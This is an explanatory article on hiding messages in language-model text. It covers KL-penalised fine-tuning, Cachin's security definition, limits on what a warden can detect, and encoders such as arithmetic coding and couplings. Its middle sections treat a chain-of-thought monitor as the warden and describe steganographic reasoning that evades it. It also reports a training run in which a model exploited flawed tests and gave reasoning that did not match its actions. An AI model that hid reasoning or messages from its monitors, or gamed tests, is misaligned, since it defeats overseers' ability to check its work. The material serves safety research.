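# Hiding information in language-model text at little or no KL cost

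## Language models, hidden messages and the KL penalty

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, such as a photograph or a paragraph of prose. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are well suited to it because they produce text through a long series of random choices, and whoever controls those choices can use them to encode information. Cryptographers study the technique as a way for people to communicate under surveillance. AI safety researchers worry that a model under human supervision might use it to pass messages, or to work through a problem, in text that its supervisors read and think is innocent.

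Developers often train language models with a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of a model's text has moved from that of an earlier, trusted model. This penalty is only a partial obstacle to hidden messages, because a model can sometimes hide information with little or no change to that distribution.

### How a language model picks its words

A language model works with tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. For example, a model might split "unwanted" into "un", "want" and "ed" (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography*). Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A much simpler program, the sampler, then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the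 next position. The probability of a whole text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

*Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Ziegler, Deng and Rush, 2019) gives a toy example in which a language model can follow the word "Once" only with "upon" or "I", each with probability one half. Either word reads naturally. A text with 100 such choices has 2^100 (about 10^30) possible versions, all equally typical of the model. Someone who asked for a story and got one of them would have been just as happy with countless other versions.

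The probabilities at real forks are rarely so even. Developers also adjust the probabilities before sampling, by sharpening them with a setting called temperature or by discarding unlikely tokens. Ziegler and colleagues kept only the 300 most probable tokens in many of their runs. The distribution of a model's text therefore depends on the sampler's settings as well as on the model.

Entropy measures how much choice a fork offers. For probabilities p, it is

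H(p) = −Σ p·log₂ p,

in bits. With "upon" and "I" at one half each, H = 1 bit, the same as a fair coin. At 0.9 and 0.1 the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, and if the model always writes "upon" it is zero.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two distributions over the same options:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p·log(p/q).

Suppose training shifts the model from an even split to 0.9 for "upon" and 0.1 for "I". The divergence of the new model from the old is 0.9·log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log₂(0.1/0.5), which is 0.763 − 0.232, or 0.531 bits. Machine-learning work mostly uses natural logarithms, which give the result in nats. One bit is 0.693 nats, so the same divergence is 0.368 nats. The divergence is the average weight of evidence, per draw, that the text comes from the new model and not the old one, for an observer who knows both distributions. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.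 It is not symmetric, and swapping the two models gives 0.737 bits.

### The prisoners' problem

Steganography is usually explained with the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons devised in the early 1980s. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter and will stop the exchange if anything looks suspicious. An encrypted letter would look suspicious, so the writer has to produce a letter that seems harmless but from which the other prisoner, and not the warden, can recover the plan. The other prisoner does this with a key, a secret the two agreed on beforehand. Cryptographers usually assume that the warden knows everything about the hiding method except the key.

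Ziegler and colleagues distinguish encryption, which protects the content of a message but reveals that somebody is sending one, from steganography, which hides the fact of the communication. The two combine well. In the schemes that Qi and colleagues review, the writer typically encrypts the message first, which makes it look like a string of random bits, and then hides those bits in the text.

Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, described a way to send one hidden bit alongside an approved message. The idea came from work on verifying a nuclear test ban, in which a host country would want to check that monitoring messages leaving its territory contained only what the treaty allowed. The host therefore holds a key that decrypts every message. Unknown to the host, the sender has two encryption keys, which produce different ciphers that decrypt to the same approved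 message. The sender uses the first key to signal 0 and the second to signal 1. The receiver decrypts the message, encrypts it again with each key and sees which result matches the cipher that arrived. The host decrypts the cipher, finds the expected words and concludes that nothing is hidden in the message. Simmons remarks that this is technically true, because the extra bit is in the choice of which cipher to send.

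The two prisoners can use "Once upon" and "Once I" in the same way. If they agree that "upon" means 0 and "I" means 1, they can pass one bit in an opening that the warden has no reason to question. Older methods edited an existing text, for example by swapping synonyms, and could hide very little in it. Ziegler and colleagues cite a figure of 2 bits per tweet. A language model can instead generate an entire text that encodes the message. In one demonstration by Ziegler and colleagues, a passage about the birthdate of a North Korean leader encodes a warning that a supposed friend named Eve is really a stalker.

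How easily a warden with a computer could detect such texts depends on how much their distribution differs from that of innocent text. Qi and colleagues, following Christian Cachin's 1998 definition, call a scheme perfectly secure when the KL divergence between the distributions of innocent and message-carrying text is zero.

### Training with a KL penalty

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model usually goes through further training, called fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, a common form of fine-tuning, the model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. The reward may come from a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, or from an automatic check, such as comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the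 known solution.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the objective of maximising reward alone causes a language model's output to lose variety. If one text scores higher than every other, the best possible policy (the model under training) writes that text every time. Even if the score matched human preferences perfectly, a storytelling model would end up with a single story. In practice the collapse is partial, and researchers have reported repetitive, less fluent and less varied text in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

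The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, often the model as it stood before this round of training. With π for the policy, π0 for the reference model and r for the reward, the objective becomes

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π0),

where E[r] is the average reward of the policy's own texts. The coefficient β sets the exchange rate: the larger it is, the more reward a given departure from the reference model has to earn.

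This objective has an exact optimum. For each text x,

π*(x) = π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, take the reference model's probability for each text, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescale. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) states the result for both sources of reward, human preference and automatic checking, since only the origin of r differs.

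*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. The KL penalty is an average over the policy's texts, so the objective can be written as a single expectation, β·E[r/β − log(π/π0)]. The expression in brackets equals log(π0·exp(r/β)/π), and π0·exp(r/β) is Z·π* by definition. The objective is therefore β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is never positive and equals zero only when the policy is π*.

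In the two-token example, suppose "upon" has a reward of 1 and "I" has a reward of 0, the reference model gives each token a probability of 0.5, and β is 0.455. Three policies then compare as follows.

| Policy | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split, as in the reference model | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 |
| "upon" 0.9, "I" 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.368 | 0.733 |
| Always "upon" | 1.00 | 0.693 | 0.685 |

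The middle row is the optimum. Always choosing "upon" would raise the reward by another tenth of a point, but it would raise the penalty by more.

If two texts earn the same reward, the exponential factor in the formula is the same for both and cancels from the ratio of their probabilities, so the optimal policy has the same ratio as the reference model. This matters for hidden messages because training that rewards only correct answers would, at the optimum, leave the choice among equally correct wordings as random as it was before.

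*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) lists three practical reasons for the KL penalty: it limits the drift of the model's language away from ordinary text, the over-optimisation of an imperfect reward, and the loss of abilities the model already had. Over-optimisation is a risk because a reward model only approximates human judgement, and some texts score well by exploiting its errors. The penalty discourages such texts when the reference model would rarely write them. This protection is far from complete. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, report a run in which a model learned to exploit flawed tests despite the penalty and gave reasoning that did not match what it did. A run without the penalty produced the same exploit, but with reasoning that did match.

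There are too many possible texts to list, so training code estimates the divergence from texts the policy writes. The simplest estimate, as Shah and colleagues describe it, averages the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's for each sampled token. In the middle row of the table, a sampled "upon" contributes +0.588 nats and a sampled "I" contributes −1.609, and over many samples the average approaches 0.368. The code uses the probabilities the two models assigned as the text was written, whereas a warden without access to the model would have to collect finished texts and count how often each word appears.

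Shah and colleagues show that several common ways of inserting the estimate into training, including the one that the GRPO algorithm made standard, push the policy in a direction that differs from the true gradient of the penalised objective. In their experiments, some of the biased versions trained stably, while others became unstable or collapsed. A real training run may therefore produce a policy that differs from π*, the optimum of the penalised objective.

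### Summed or averaged

The KL divergence of a whole text is the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens, and the objective above uses that sum. Some training code instead divides the sum by the number of tokens, so the same β gives a penalty of very different strength.

If the policy departs from the reference model by 0.01 nats at each token of a 1,000-token text, the sum is 10 nats and the average is 0.01. With β at 0.1, the summed penalty lowers the reward by 1 point, which cancels the benefit of a correct answer worth 1 point, while the averaged penalty lowers it by 0.001. For texts of fixed length T, averaging has the same effect as summing and dividing β by T.

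The gap between the summed and averaged divergence is just as wide when the policy departs from the reference model in only one place. Suppose the two match everywhere except at one fork, where the reference model is equally likely to write either of two words and the policy always writes "upon". The summed divergence is 0.693 nats whatever the length of the text. The averaged divergence falls with length, from 0.0069 nats in a text of 100 tokens to 0.0007 in one of 1,000. We therefore can't tell much from β about how strongly a penalty discourages anything unless we know whether the divergence is summed or averaged.

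The phrase "token-level KL" has another meaning, unrelated to averaging. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses it for a method that adjusts each token's probability according to the divergence at that token alone. Under the sequence-level method, the adjustment also reflects the divergence at every later position. If an early phrase leads the policy into a passage the reference model would hardly ever write, only sequence-level training discourages the phrase as well as the passage.

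### Messages and reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This helps them solve long problems, because they can read their earlier steps and build on them. Developers can also inspect the chain of thought with a monitor, which is a person, a rule or another model that checks the text for unwanted content, such as a plan to cheat on a test.

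*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) spells out the argument that monitoring depends on. If a task is too hard for a model without written steps, and the written steps contain no trace of that task, the model is probably not doing it. The argument fails if the model can do the work inside text that appears to be about something else. In terms of the prisoners' problem, the monitor is the warden and the model is the writer. The reader may be a second model, or the same model a few sentences later.

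Schulz and colleagues separate three behaviours, and their experiments supply a compact example of each.

In steganographic messaging, a model hides a value it already has. In one code, a plain word stands for 0, a bold word for 1 and an italic word for 2. To hide the sequence 1, 0, 2 in a sentence that begins "The train covers 120 km", the model sets "The" in bold, leaves "train" plain and puts "covers" in italics. The sentence still answers a question about the train, and the model calculates nothing while writing it.

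Encoded reasoning means calculating step by step in a form that readers cannot follow, without trying to make the text look ordinary. For example, a model might write "disclaim" for 0 (even) and "overshadow" for 1 (odd). To track whether the running total of the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 is even or odd, it would write "overshadow disclaim disclaim overshadow overshadow". A monitor would immediately see that the text was strange, but might not know what the model was doing.

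In steganographic reasoning, a model calculates step by step inside text that looks as if it is about something else. Schulz and colleagues ask a model to solve a packing problem by trying a series of arbitrary selections of items. A reader sees only attempts to pack a bag, but the model includes or omits the first item in each selection to record whether a hidden count is even or odd. It can then look back at the last selection to work out whether the count is even or odd at the next step.

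All three differ from an unfaithful chain of thought, in which the displayed reasoning does not match the process that produced the answer. An unfaithful explanation may contain no hidden information.

Terminology varies between authors. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, use "encoded reasoning" for what Schulz and colleagues call steganographic reasoning. In this kind of reasoning, a model records intermediate steps by choosing among phrasings that would be equally good for the user, and then reads those steps back. In their example, the model must first work out a US election year from a short biography, and each of 18 possible years has its own opening sentence, with "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand" standing for 1972. Skaf and colleagues apply the term "steganographic" to reasoning that Schulz and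 colleagues would call merely encoded, because it isn't disguised as innocent text. A claim that models have learned "encoded reasoning" can therefore describe either conspicuous gibberish or a well-disguised calculation, and the second is much more worrying for anyone who relies on a monitor.

KL divergence now has two uses. For the prisoners, zero divergence from innocent text means that the warden cannot detect the hidden message. For the developer, divergence from the reference model is what training penalizes. If the innocent text is the reference model's own output, both divergences are measured from the same distribution, but their values can differ. Suppose the hidden bit is as random as a coin flip. A warden who reads many openings finds "upon" in about half of them, the same rate as in the reference model's output, but the policy, given the bit, may have assigned "upon" a probability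 of one. If hiding a message can leave the distribution of the text unchanged, how can a penalty on changing that distribution discourage it?

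## Zero KL divergence as the definition of secure hiding

Cachin (1998; journal version 2004) treats the warden's job as a statistical test. An innocent prisoner draws each letter from the cover distribution, P_C, while a prisoner hiding a message draws it from the stegotext distribution, P_S. The warden reads the letter and must decide which distribution it came from.

In the setup of *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (Sokota et al., 2024), the warden and both prisoners know P_C. The warden may also know how the prisoners generate their key and what kind of messages they tend to send, but he does not know the key itself or the random draws the writer makes while encoding. To him, P_S is therefore an average over every key, message and random draw the prisoners might have used.

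The warden accuses an innocent letter with probability α (a false alarm) and lets a stegotext through with probability β (a missed detection). If he decides without reading the letters, α + β = 1. For example, accusing nobody gives α = 0 and β = 1, and tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each. His advantage is how far he gets α + β below 1, or 1 − α − β. This equals the share of stegotexts he catches minus the share of innocent letters he accuses.

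The best possible advantage equals the total variation distance between P_C and P_S, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) applies this standard result to hidden radio transmissions, where the warden faces the same test. If innocent letters open with "Once upon" or "Once I" equally often and stegotexts use "upon" 90% of the time, the distance is 0.4. The warden achieves this advantage by accusing every letter that opens with "Once upon", which flags 90% of stegotexts and 50% of innocent letters.

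Cachin measured security by the KL divergence D(P_C‖P_S). A scheme is ε-secure if this divergence is less than ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero.

### From divergence to error rates

Any method the warden uses ends in one of two verdicts, so it sorts all possible letters into two piles. By the data-processing inequality, processing data cannot increase the KL divergence between its two possible sources, so the divergence between the warden's verdicts on innocent letters and on stegotexts can't exceed D(P_C‖P_S). Suppose innocent letters have four equally likely openings, while stegotexts use the same openings 40%, 10%, 25% and 25% of the time. D(P_C‖P_S) is then 0.112 nats. If the warden accuses letters with either of the first two openings, he accuses half the letters in both cases, and the divergence between his verdicts is zero. If he accuses only letters with the first opening, he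 accuses 25% of innocent letters and 40% of stegotexts, and the divergence is 0.050 nats.

The warden accuses a share α of innocent letters and a share 1 − β of stegotexts. Writing out the divergence between his verdicts gives

α·ln(α/(1−β)) + (1−α)·ln((1−α)/β) ≤ D(P_C‖P_S).

If the warden never accuses an innocent prisoner, α is zero, the first term disappears and the rest simplifies to β ≥ e^(−D). At D = 0.01 nats, he must miss at least 99% of stegotexts.

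A warden who tolerates some false alarms can do better, but Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to at most √(D/2), with D in nats. At D = 0.01 the limit is 0.071, so no test's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than about 7 percentage points. If half of all letters carry messages, the warden is right at most 53.5% of the time. The table shows the limits from the exact inequality at three false-alarm rates.

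| Innocent letters accused | Most stegotexts caught, at D = 0.01 nats | Advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| 5% | 8.7% | 3.7 |
| 50% | 57.0% | 7.0 |

A warden can therefore get the 7-point advantage only by accusing about half of the innocent. A warden who must keep false alarms rare, as anyone monitoring a large volume of text must, gains much less from the same divergence. These limits hold for every possible test. Such a guarantee is useful because, as *Information-Theoretic Bounds for Steganography in Multimedia* (2022) explains, the writer doesn't know which test the warden will use and so has to plan for the best one.

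### Many letters

A divergence that is harmless in one letter may be harmful in a long correspondence. If the letters are independent, their divergences add, so n letters at 0.01 nats each total 0.01n nats. After 100 letters the total is 1 nat, and a warden who makes no false alarms may miss as few as 37% of the correspondences that carry messages. After 500 letters, he may miss as few as 0.7%. The Chernoff–Stein lemma, which Bash and colleagues cite, shows that the best warden improves at about this rate. If he holds his false-alarm rate at a fixed low level, his chance of a miss eventually shrinks roughly like e^(−nD), where D is the divergence per letter.

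A writer with an imperfect scheme must therefore hide less in each letter as the correspondence grows. Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023) state the resulting square root law in *Information Forensics and Security*, a review of 25 years of research. Over n images, the total hidden payload can grow only in proportion to √n if the sender is to avoid near-certain detection. The square root arises because KL divergence near zero grows with the square of the shift in probabilities. Shifting an even split to 51:49 produces a divergence of 0.0002 nats, and doubling the shift to 52:48 produces 0.0008, four times as much. A writer who sends 100 times as many letters must therefore make each shift ten times smaller to keep the total divergence constant. If the payload per letter is proportional to the shift, the whole correspondence then carries only ten times as much.

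With a perfectly secure scheme, no evidence accumulates, and the payload can grow in proportion to the number of letters. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) shows that the limit under Cachin's definition is the entropy of the innocent source. If each opening has one bit of entropy, 10,000 letters can carry 10,000 hidden bits in their openings without giving the warden any evidence of hiding. The practical difference between zero divergence and a very small one is therefore large over many letters.

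For long sequences, Cachin also proposed a weaker requirement, that the divergence divided by the length of the sequence should approach zero. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, object that calling this "perfect" security is misleading. Suppose the total divergence of an N-token text is √N nats. At 10,000 tokens, the total is 100 nats and the average is 0.01. At a million tokens, the average falls to 0.001, but the total rises to 1,000. The average approaches zero while the warden may become practically certain that the text hides a message. If every token were an independent draw from the same distribution, the average would be the same at every length and could approach zero only by being zero, but tokens in language are not drawn this way. The warden's errors depend on the total divergence, so, as with the KL penalty, it matters whether a reported divergence is a sum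 or an average.

### What the definition assumes

Cachin's warden is passive, meaning he reads the letters but doesn't alter them. An active warden, in Wang and Moulin's terms, adds noise to disrupt any hidden message, whether or not he has detected one. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002) recount in *Provably Secure Steganography* that wartime postal censors did this, sometimes deleting innocent-looking sentences or whole paragraphs at random. Zero divergence does not protect against such deletions. *Public-Key Steganography with Active Attacks*, by Backes and Cachin, considers an adversary who also writes to the receiver and learns which of his texts the receiver takes to contain a message and how the receiver decodes them. Cachin's original definition does not cover this case either.

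The prisoners also need a shared key. If they had none, the warden could run the same decoder as the receiver, and if a sensible sentence came out, he would know that the letter contained a hidden message. Von Ahn and Hopper note in *Public-Key Steganography* that security against a warden with unlimited computing power is impossible for two parties who have never exchanged a secret.

The prisoners also use the key to encrypt the message before hiding it. Suppose 90% of the bits in their messages are 0. If they encode those bits directly, with "upon" for 0 as before, "upon" appears in 90% of openings where the warden expects 50%, and D(P_C‖P_S) is 0.511 nats per letter. To prevent this, the writer takes one random key bit for each message bit and flips the message bit if the key bit is 1. The result is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the message. The receiver uses the same key to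 reverse the flips.

This method, called a one-time pad, needs a new key bit for each message bit. If the prisoners reuse a key bit, each of the two openings encoded with it is still perfectly random on its own, but the pair is not. The two openings match whenever their message bits match, which happens 82% of the time in this example, compared with 50% for innocent openings.

Finally, the writer has to know the cover distribution. Barni and colleagues explain that steganography in photographs is always imperfect in practice because nobody has an exact statistical model of what cameras produce. Some methods avoid this requirement but have drawbacks. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) gives a perfectly secure method for unknown distributions, provided that each symbol depends only on a fixed number of earlier ones. Wang and Moulin describe another of Cachin's schemes, in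 which the prisoners agree on a hash function, a rule that turns any text into a short string of bits. The writer searches a collection of innocent texts for one whose hash is the message. To send 20 bits, she would have to try about a million texts.

This sampling requirement applies beyond the hash scheme. In *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography*, Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008) proved that if a writer can draw samples of innocent text but knows little else about its distribution, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of bits hidden in each document. A language model removes this obstacle because it gives the exact probability of every possible next token. An encoder can use those probabilities to hide many bits in a text at zero divergence.

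### Wardens with limited computers

Because a one-time pad is inconvenient, real systems usually stretch a short key into a long string of bits that only look random. Such systems are not perfectly secure in Cachin's sense. A 128-bit key can produce at most 2^128 different strings, but there are 2^1000 possible strings of 1,000 bits. If the warden knows which message to expect, almost all of the texts an innocent writer might produce are impossible for the prisoner to produce with any key. These texts have probability zero under P_S, so D(P_C‖P_S) is infinite. The warden could in principle test a letter by trying every key, but no computer could finish the search in practice.

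Hopper and colleagues therefore defined security by what a warden can compute. In their version of the test, the warden can draw as many innocent texts as he likes. He then submits messages he chooses to a machine, which either hides them with a secret key or discards them and returns innocent text of the same length. He must guess which it does. His advantage is the difference between the probabilities that he answers "hiding" in the two cases. A scheme is secure if, for every warden whose running time is at most polynomial in the key length, this advantage shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the key gets longer.

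This warden is stronger than Cachin's in one respect, since he chooses the hidden messages himself. But he has to finish his calculation in a reasonable time, which makes short keys usable. In the 2009 journal version of *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford proved that secure schemes exist if and only if the writer can sample innocent text and one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, though nobody has proved it.

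The earlier version of the paper warns that its proofs assume the writer can rewind a source of innocent text and sample from it again independently. A person can't reliably be such a source, because someone asked repeatedly for the next sentence of a letter will remember their earlier attempts. A language model doesn't have this problem, since anyone who runs it can restart it from any point in a text and sample again.

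A claim of zero divergence for a scheme that hides messages in language-model text usually covers the step that turns random bits into words. If the bits come from a cipher with a short key, the scheme as a whole has only computational security. The difference between computational and perfect security has no practical effect for any warden who can't break the cipher.

### Model text and human text

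Perfect security is relative to a cover distribution. If the prisoners generate letters with a language model, the natural choice for P_C is the distribution of the model's output, which a good encoder can match exactly. But the warden may expect letters written by people, which have a different distribution.

Suppose people open letters with "Once upon" 70% of the time and the model does so 50% of the time. Stegotext that matches the model exactly has zero divergence from model text but a divergence of D = 0.082 nats from human text. Over fifty letters, this adds up to about 4 nats, enough for a warden with good statistics on human letters to become fairly confident that something is wrong. He won't have detected the hidden message, since innocent text from the same model would look just as suspicious, but he will have reason to doubt prisoners who claimed to have written the letters themselves.

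Pang (2024), in *A Plug-and-Play Method for Improving Imperceptibility and Capacity*, measured this problem by running three hiding schemes, all meant to preserve a model's distribution, on Qwen, Mistral and Llama models. Compared with real comments from the film site IMDB, the output had visibly different word frequencies, and standard classifiers trained on both kinds of text could tell them apart. Pang's remedy adjusts the model's probabilities before the encoder uses them, partly by moving them towards the target site's word frequencies, which takes about 100 sample texts. This brings the stegotext closer to human writing but further from the unadjusted model's output, so a warden expecting that output would have more to notice.

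Someone monitoring an AI system is usually in this last position. They already know that a model wrote the text, so differences between model and human writing don't help them detect a hidden message. The relevant cover distribution is the reference model's output distribution for the same prompt and sampler settings. If a developer compares the text with output at a different temperature, or with answers to different prompts, some divergence will appear even when nothing is hidden.

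### The direction of the divergence

If the reference model's output is the cover distribution, Cachin's definition and the KL penalty compare similar distributions in opposite order. Cachin's D(P_C‖P_S) averages over innocent texts, whereas the policy comes first in the penalty, which therefore averages over the policy's texts.

The order of the two distributions can matter a great deal. Suppose the reference model chooses "upon" and "I" equally often, and a writer always chooses "upon". D(P_C‖P_S) is infinite, because innocent text contains a word that the writer never uses, while D(P_S‖P_C), the direction used in the penalty, is 0.693 nats. Suppose instead that the writer imitates the reference model 90% of the time and otherwise uses a word that the model never would. Then D(P_C‖P_S) is 0.105 nats and D(P_S‖P_C) is infinite. A warden can accuse anyone who uses that word without risking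 a false alarm, but he misses the 90% of the writer's letters that lack it. This miss rate is the minimum that β ≥ e^(−D) allows.

A small KL divergence in either direction limits how well the warden can tell the two distributions apart, because Pinsker's inequality applies both ways and total variation distance is symmetric. Each divergence is zero exactly when the distributions are identical, so a perfectly secure scheme also has zero divergence from the reference model in the penalty's direction, as long as P_S is the distribution that the warden sees. The training code, however, uses the probabilities that the policy assigns when it already has the message.

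## How an encoder hides bits without changing the distribution of text

An encoder is a program that draws tokens in place of the sampler. It receives samples or token probabilities from the model and replaces some or all of the sampler's random numbers with encrypted message bits. Encrypted bits behave like coin flips, so a well-designed encoder can use them without changing how often each text appears. This is difficult because token probabilities can take any value, while coin flips split the possible outcomes into halves, quarters, eighths and so on.

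### Rejection sampling

In the simplest encoder, the writer generates passages with the model until the hash of one equals the message, without looking at the model's probabilities. This works like Cachin's hash scheme, except that the model generates the passages and the hash depends on the key, so the hash looks random to anyone without the key. The receiver, who needs the key but not the model, recovers the message by applying the same hash to the passage.

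Hiding n bits takes about 2^n draws, so a 128-bit message would take more than 10^38. If the writer splits the message into sixteen eight-bit blocks and sends each in its own passage, each block takes about 256 draws, for a total of about 4,096. Dedić and colleagues proved a lower bound for writers who can only sample, and under that bound they can improve on 2^n by a factor of at most about 5.4.

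Searching until something matches can also distort the text. Suppose the writer uses a one-bit hash to choose between two words, "upon" with a probability of 90% under the model and "I" with 10%. The hash assigns each word a random bit, so four cases are equally likely. If both words match the message bit, or if neither does and the writer gives up and sends a random draw, "upon" appears 90% of the time. If only "upon" matches, the writer always sends it, and if only "I" matches, the writer keeps drawing until "I" turns up. Averaged over the four cases, "upon" appears 70% of the time, and a warden who expects 90% will soon notice.

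Hopper and colleagues avoid this by allowing only two draws. The writer sends the first if it matches and otherwise sends the second without checking it. At the same fork, "upon" appears 90% of the time when both words match or neither does, 99% when only "upon" matches and 81% when only "I" does. The average is exactly 90%. The method works for any distribution because a random hash accepts the first draw half the time, whatever the draw is. The writer therefore sends each draw half the time, and both come straight from the model.

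The receiver sometimes reads the wrong bit. If the passages are long enough never to repeat, the bit arrives correctly 75% of the time, but at the "upon" fork the rate is only 54.5%. The writer therefore sends each bit many times, and the receiver takes a majority vote. Dedić and colleagues calculate that even a good error-correcting code would need about five passages per bit.

For larger blocks, Hopper and colleagues let the search continue but count how often each passage has come up and include that count in the hash input. A repeated passage then gets a new chance of matching. The receiver doesn't know the count, so he assumes it was one and decodes the wrong block if it wasn't. Dedić and colleagues analyse a nearly identical scheme and find that a block fails with probability at most about 2^(n−h), where h is the min-entropy, or −log₂ of the probability of the most likely passage. If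 that probability is one in a million, h is about 20, and at most about one eight-bit block in 4,000 fails. The two sides must also keep a shared count of the blocks sent, so that the hash never gets the same input twice, and a receiver who loses count has no easy way to recover it.

### Arithmetic coding

An encoder that can read the token probabilities doesn't need to search. Compression programs use arithmetic coding to turn text into as few bits as possible, and Ziegler and colleagues run it backwards to turn random bits into text.

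The encoder treats the message as the digits of a binary fraction, so 110010 becomes 0.110010, which is 0.78125 in decimal. It then divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose the model offers the same four tokens at every position, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

| Token | Probability | Slice of the interval | Messages in the slice begin with | Bits carried |
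|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1/4 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 1/8 | 0.75 to 0.875 | 110 | 3 |
| D | 1/8 | 0.875 to 1 | 111 | 3 |

The point 0.78125 lies in C's slice, so the encoder writes C. It then divides C's slice in the same proportions. The point falls in A's part, from 0.75 to 0.8125, so the encoder writes A. It divides A's part the same way, and the point falls in B's part, from 0.78125 to 0.796875, so it writes B. In binary, every number in this last slice begins with 0.110010, so a receiver who reads "CAB" and knows the probabilities can recover all six bits.

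A random message begins with 0 half the time, with 10 a quarter of the time, and with 110 and 111 an eighth of the time each, so each token appears exactly as often as the model would write it. Each token carries an average of 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits, which is the entropy of the four probabilities.

When the probabilities aren't powers of 1/2, a token may not correspond to a whole number of bits. If A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.4, A's slice runs from 0 to 0.6. A message that begins with 0 always gives A, but one that begins with 1 may give either token, depending on its later bits. A receiver who sees A can't yet be sure of the first bit. Later tokens narrow the range until that bit is certain, so no information is lost. Over a long message, the average number of hidden bits per token still approaches the entropy.

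If the message is in English, Ziegler and colleagues first compress it with the same model and an empty prompt, which produces nearly random bits. They then expand those bits into text on a different subject. This text is about as long as the original message.

The method is no longer exact when a computer stores the slice in a fixed number of binary digits, because it has to round the boundaries. The slice shrinks with every token, and Yan and Murawaki (2026) explain in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* that the rounding is worst when the current slice is small, because few distinct values remain inside it. If only eight remain, for example, the encoder can give A five of them but not 4.8. A's probability then rises from 0.6 to 0.625, and the divergence at that token is 0.0013 nats.

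Measurements of this error vary widely. Ziegler and colleagues reported a divergence of 4 × 10⁻⁸ nats for arithmetic coding with unmodified GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Yan and Murawaki, also using GPT-2, measured an average of 0.00195 bits per token and a maximum of 0.03. Different precision settings and estimation methods may explain the gap. At Yan and Murawaki's average, the divergence over 1,000 tokens is 1.35 nats, and a warden who raises no false alarms could catch up to 74% of stegotexts of that length.

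### Couplings

Other encoders work on one token at a time. In *Provably Secure Generative Linguistic Steganography*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021) sort the tokens into groups of roughly equal total probability. The encoder uses the message bits to select a group, then draws a token at random from it. They prove that the divergence is zero if the groups' total probabilities are exactly equal, but acknowledge that real token probabilities may not allow this.

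When the next token has two options, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, they can't be split into equally likely groups. If an encoder let one bit choose between them, it would write each half the time, which gives a KL divergence of 0.029 bits. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm hides nothing in such a case. A coupling can hide 0.61 bits there with no divergence.

A coupling is a joint distribution of two quantities that leaves each with the distribution it had on its own. This one links a random message bit to the token:

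| | Token A | Token B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bit 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

To encode a 0, the encoder always writes A. To encode a 1, it writes A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. The bottom row shows that the tokens keep their original probabilities.

A receiver who sees B knows that the bit was 1. If he sees A, the bit was 0 with probability 5/6, which leaves him with 0.65 bits of uncertainty. Because A appears 60% of the time, his average remaining uncertainty is 0.39 bits. He started with one bit of uncertainty, so he learns an average of 0.61 bits from the token.

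*Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota et al., 2022) proves that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if a coupling of the encrypted message and the text induces it. Any encoder, together with random message bits, defines a joint distribution of messages and texts. The encrypted messages are uniformly distributed, and perfect security means that the texts follow the cover distribution, so the joint distribution is a coupling. Conversely, by the same argument, any such coupling induces a perfectly secure scheme.

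Security alone doesn't make a coupling useful. An encoder that ignores the bit and writes A 60% of the time is also perfectly secure, but it communicates nothing. The information that the text S carries about the encrypted message X is

I(X;S) = H(X) + H(S) − H(X,S),

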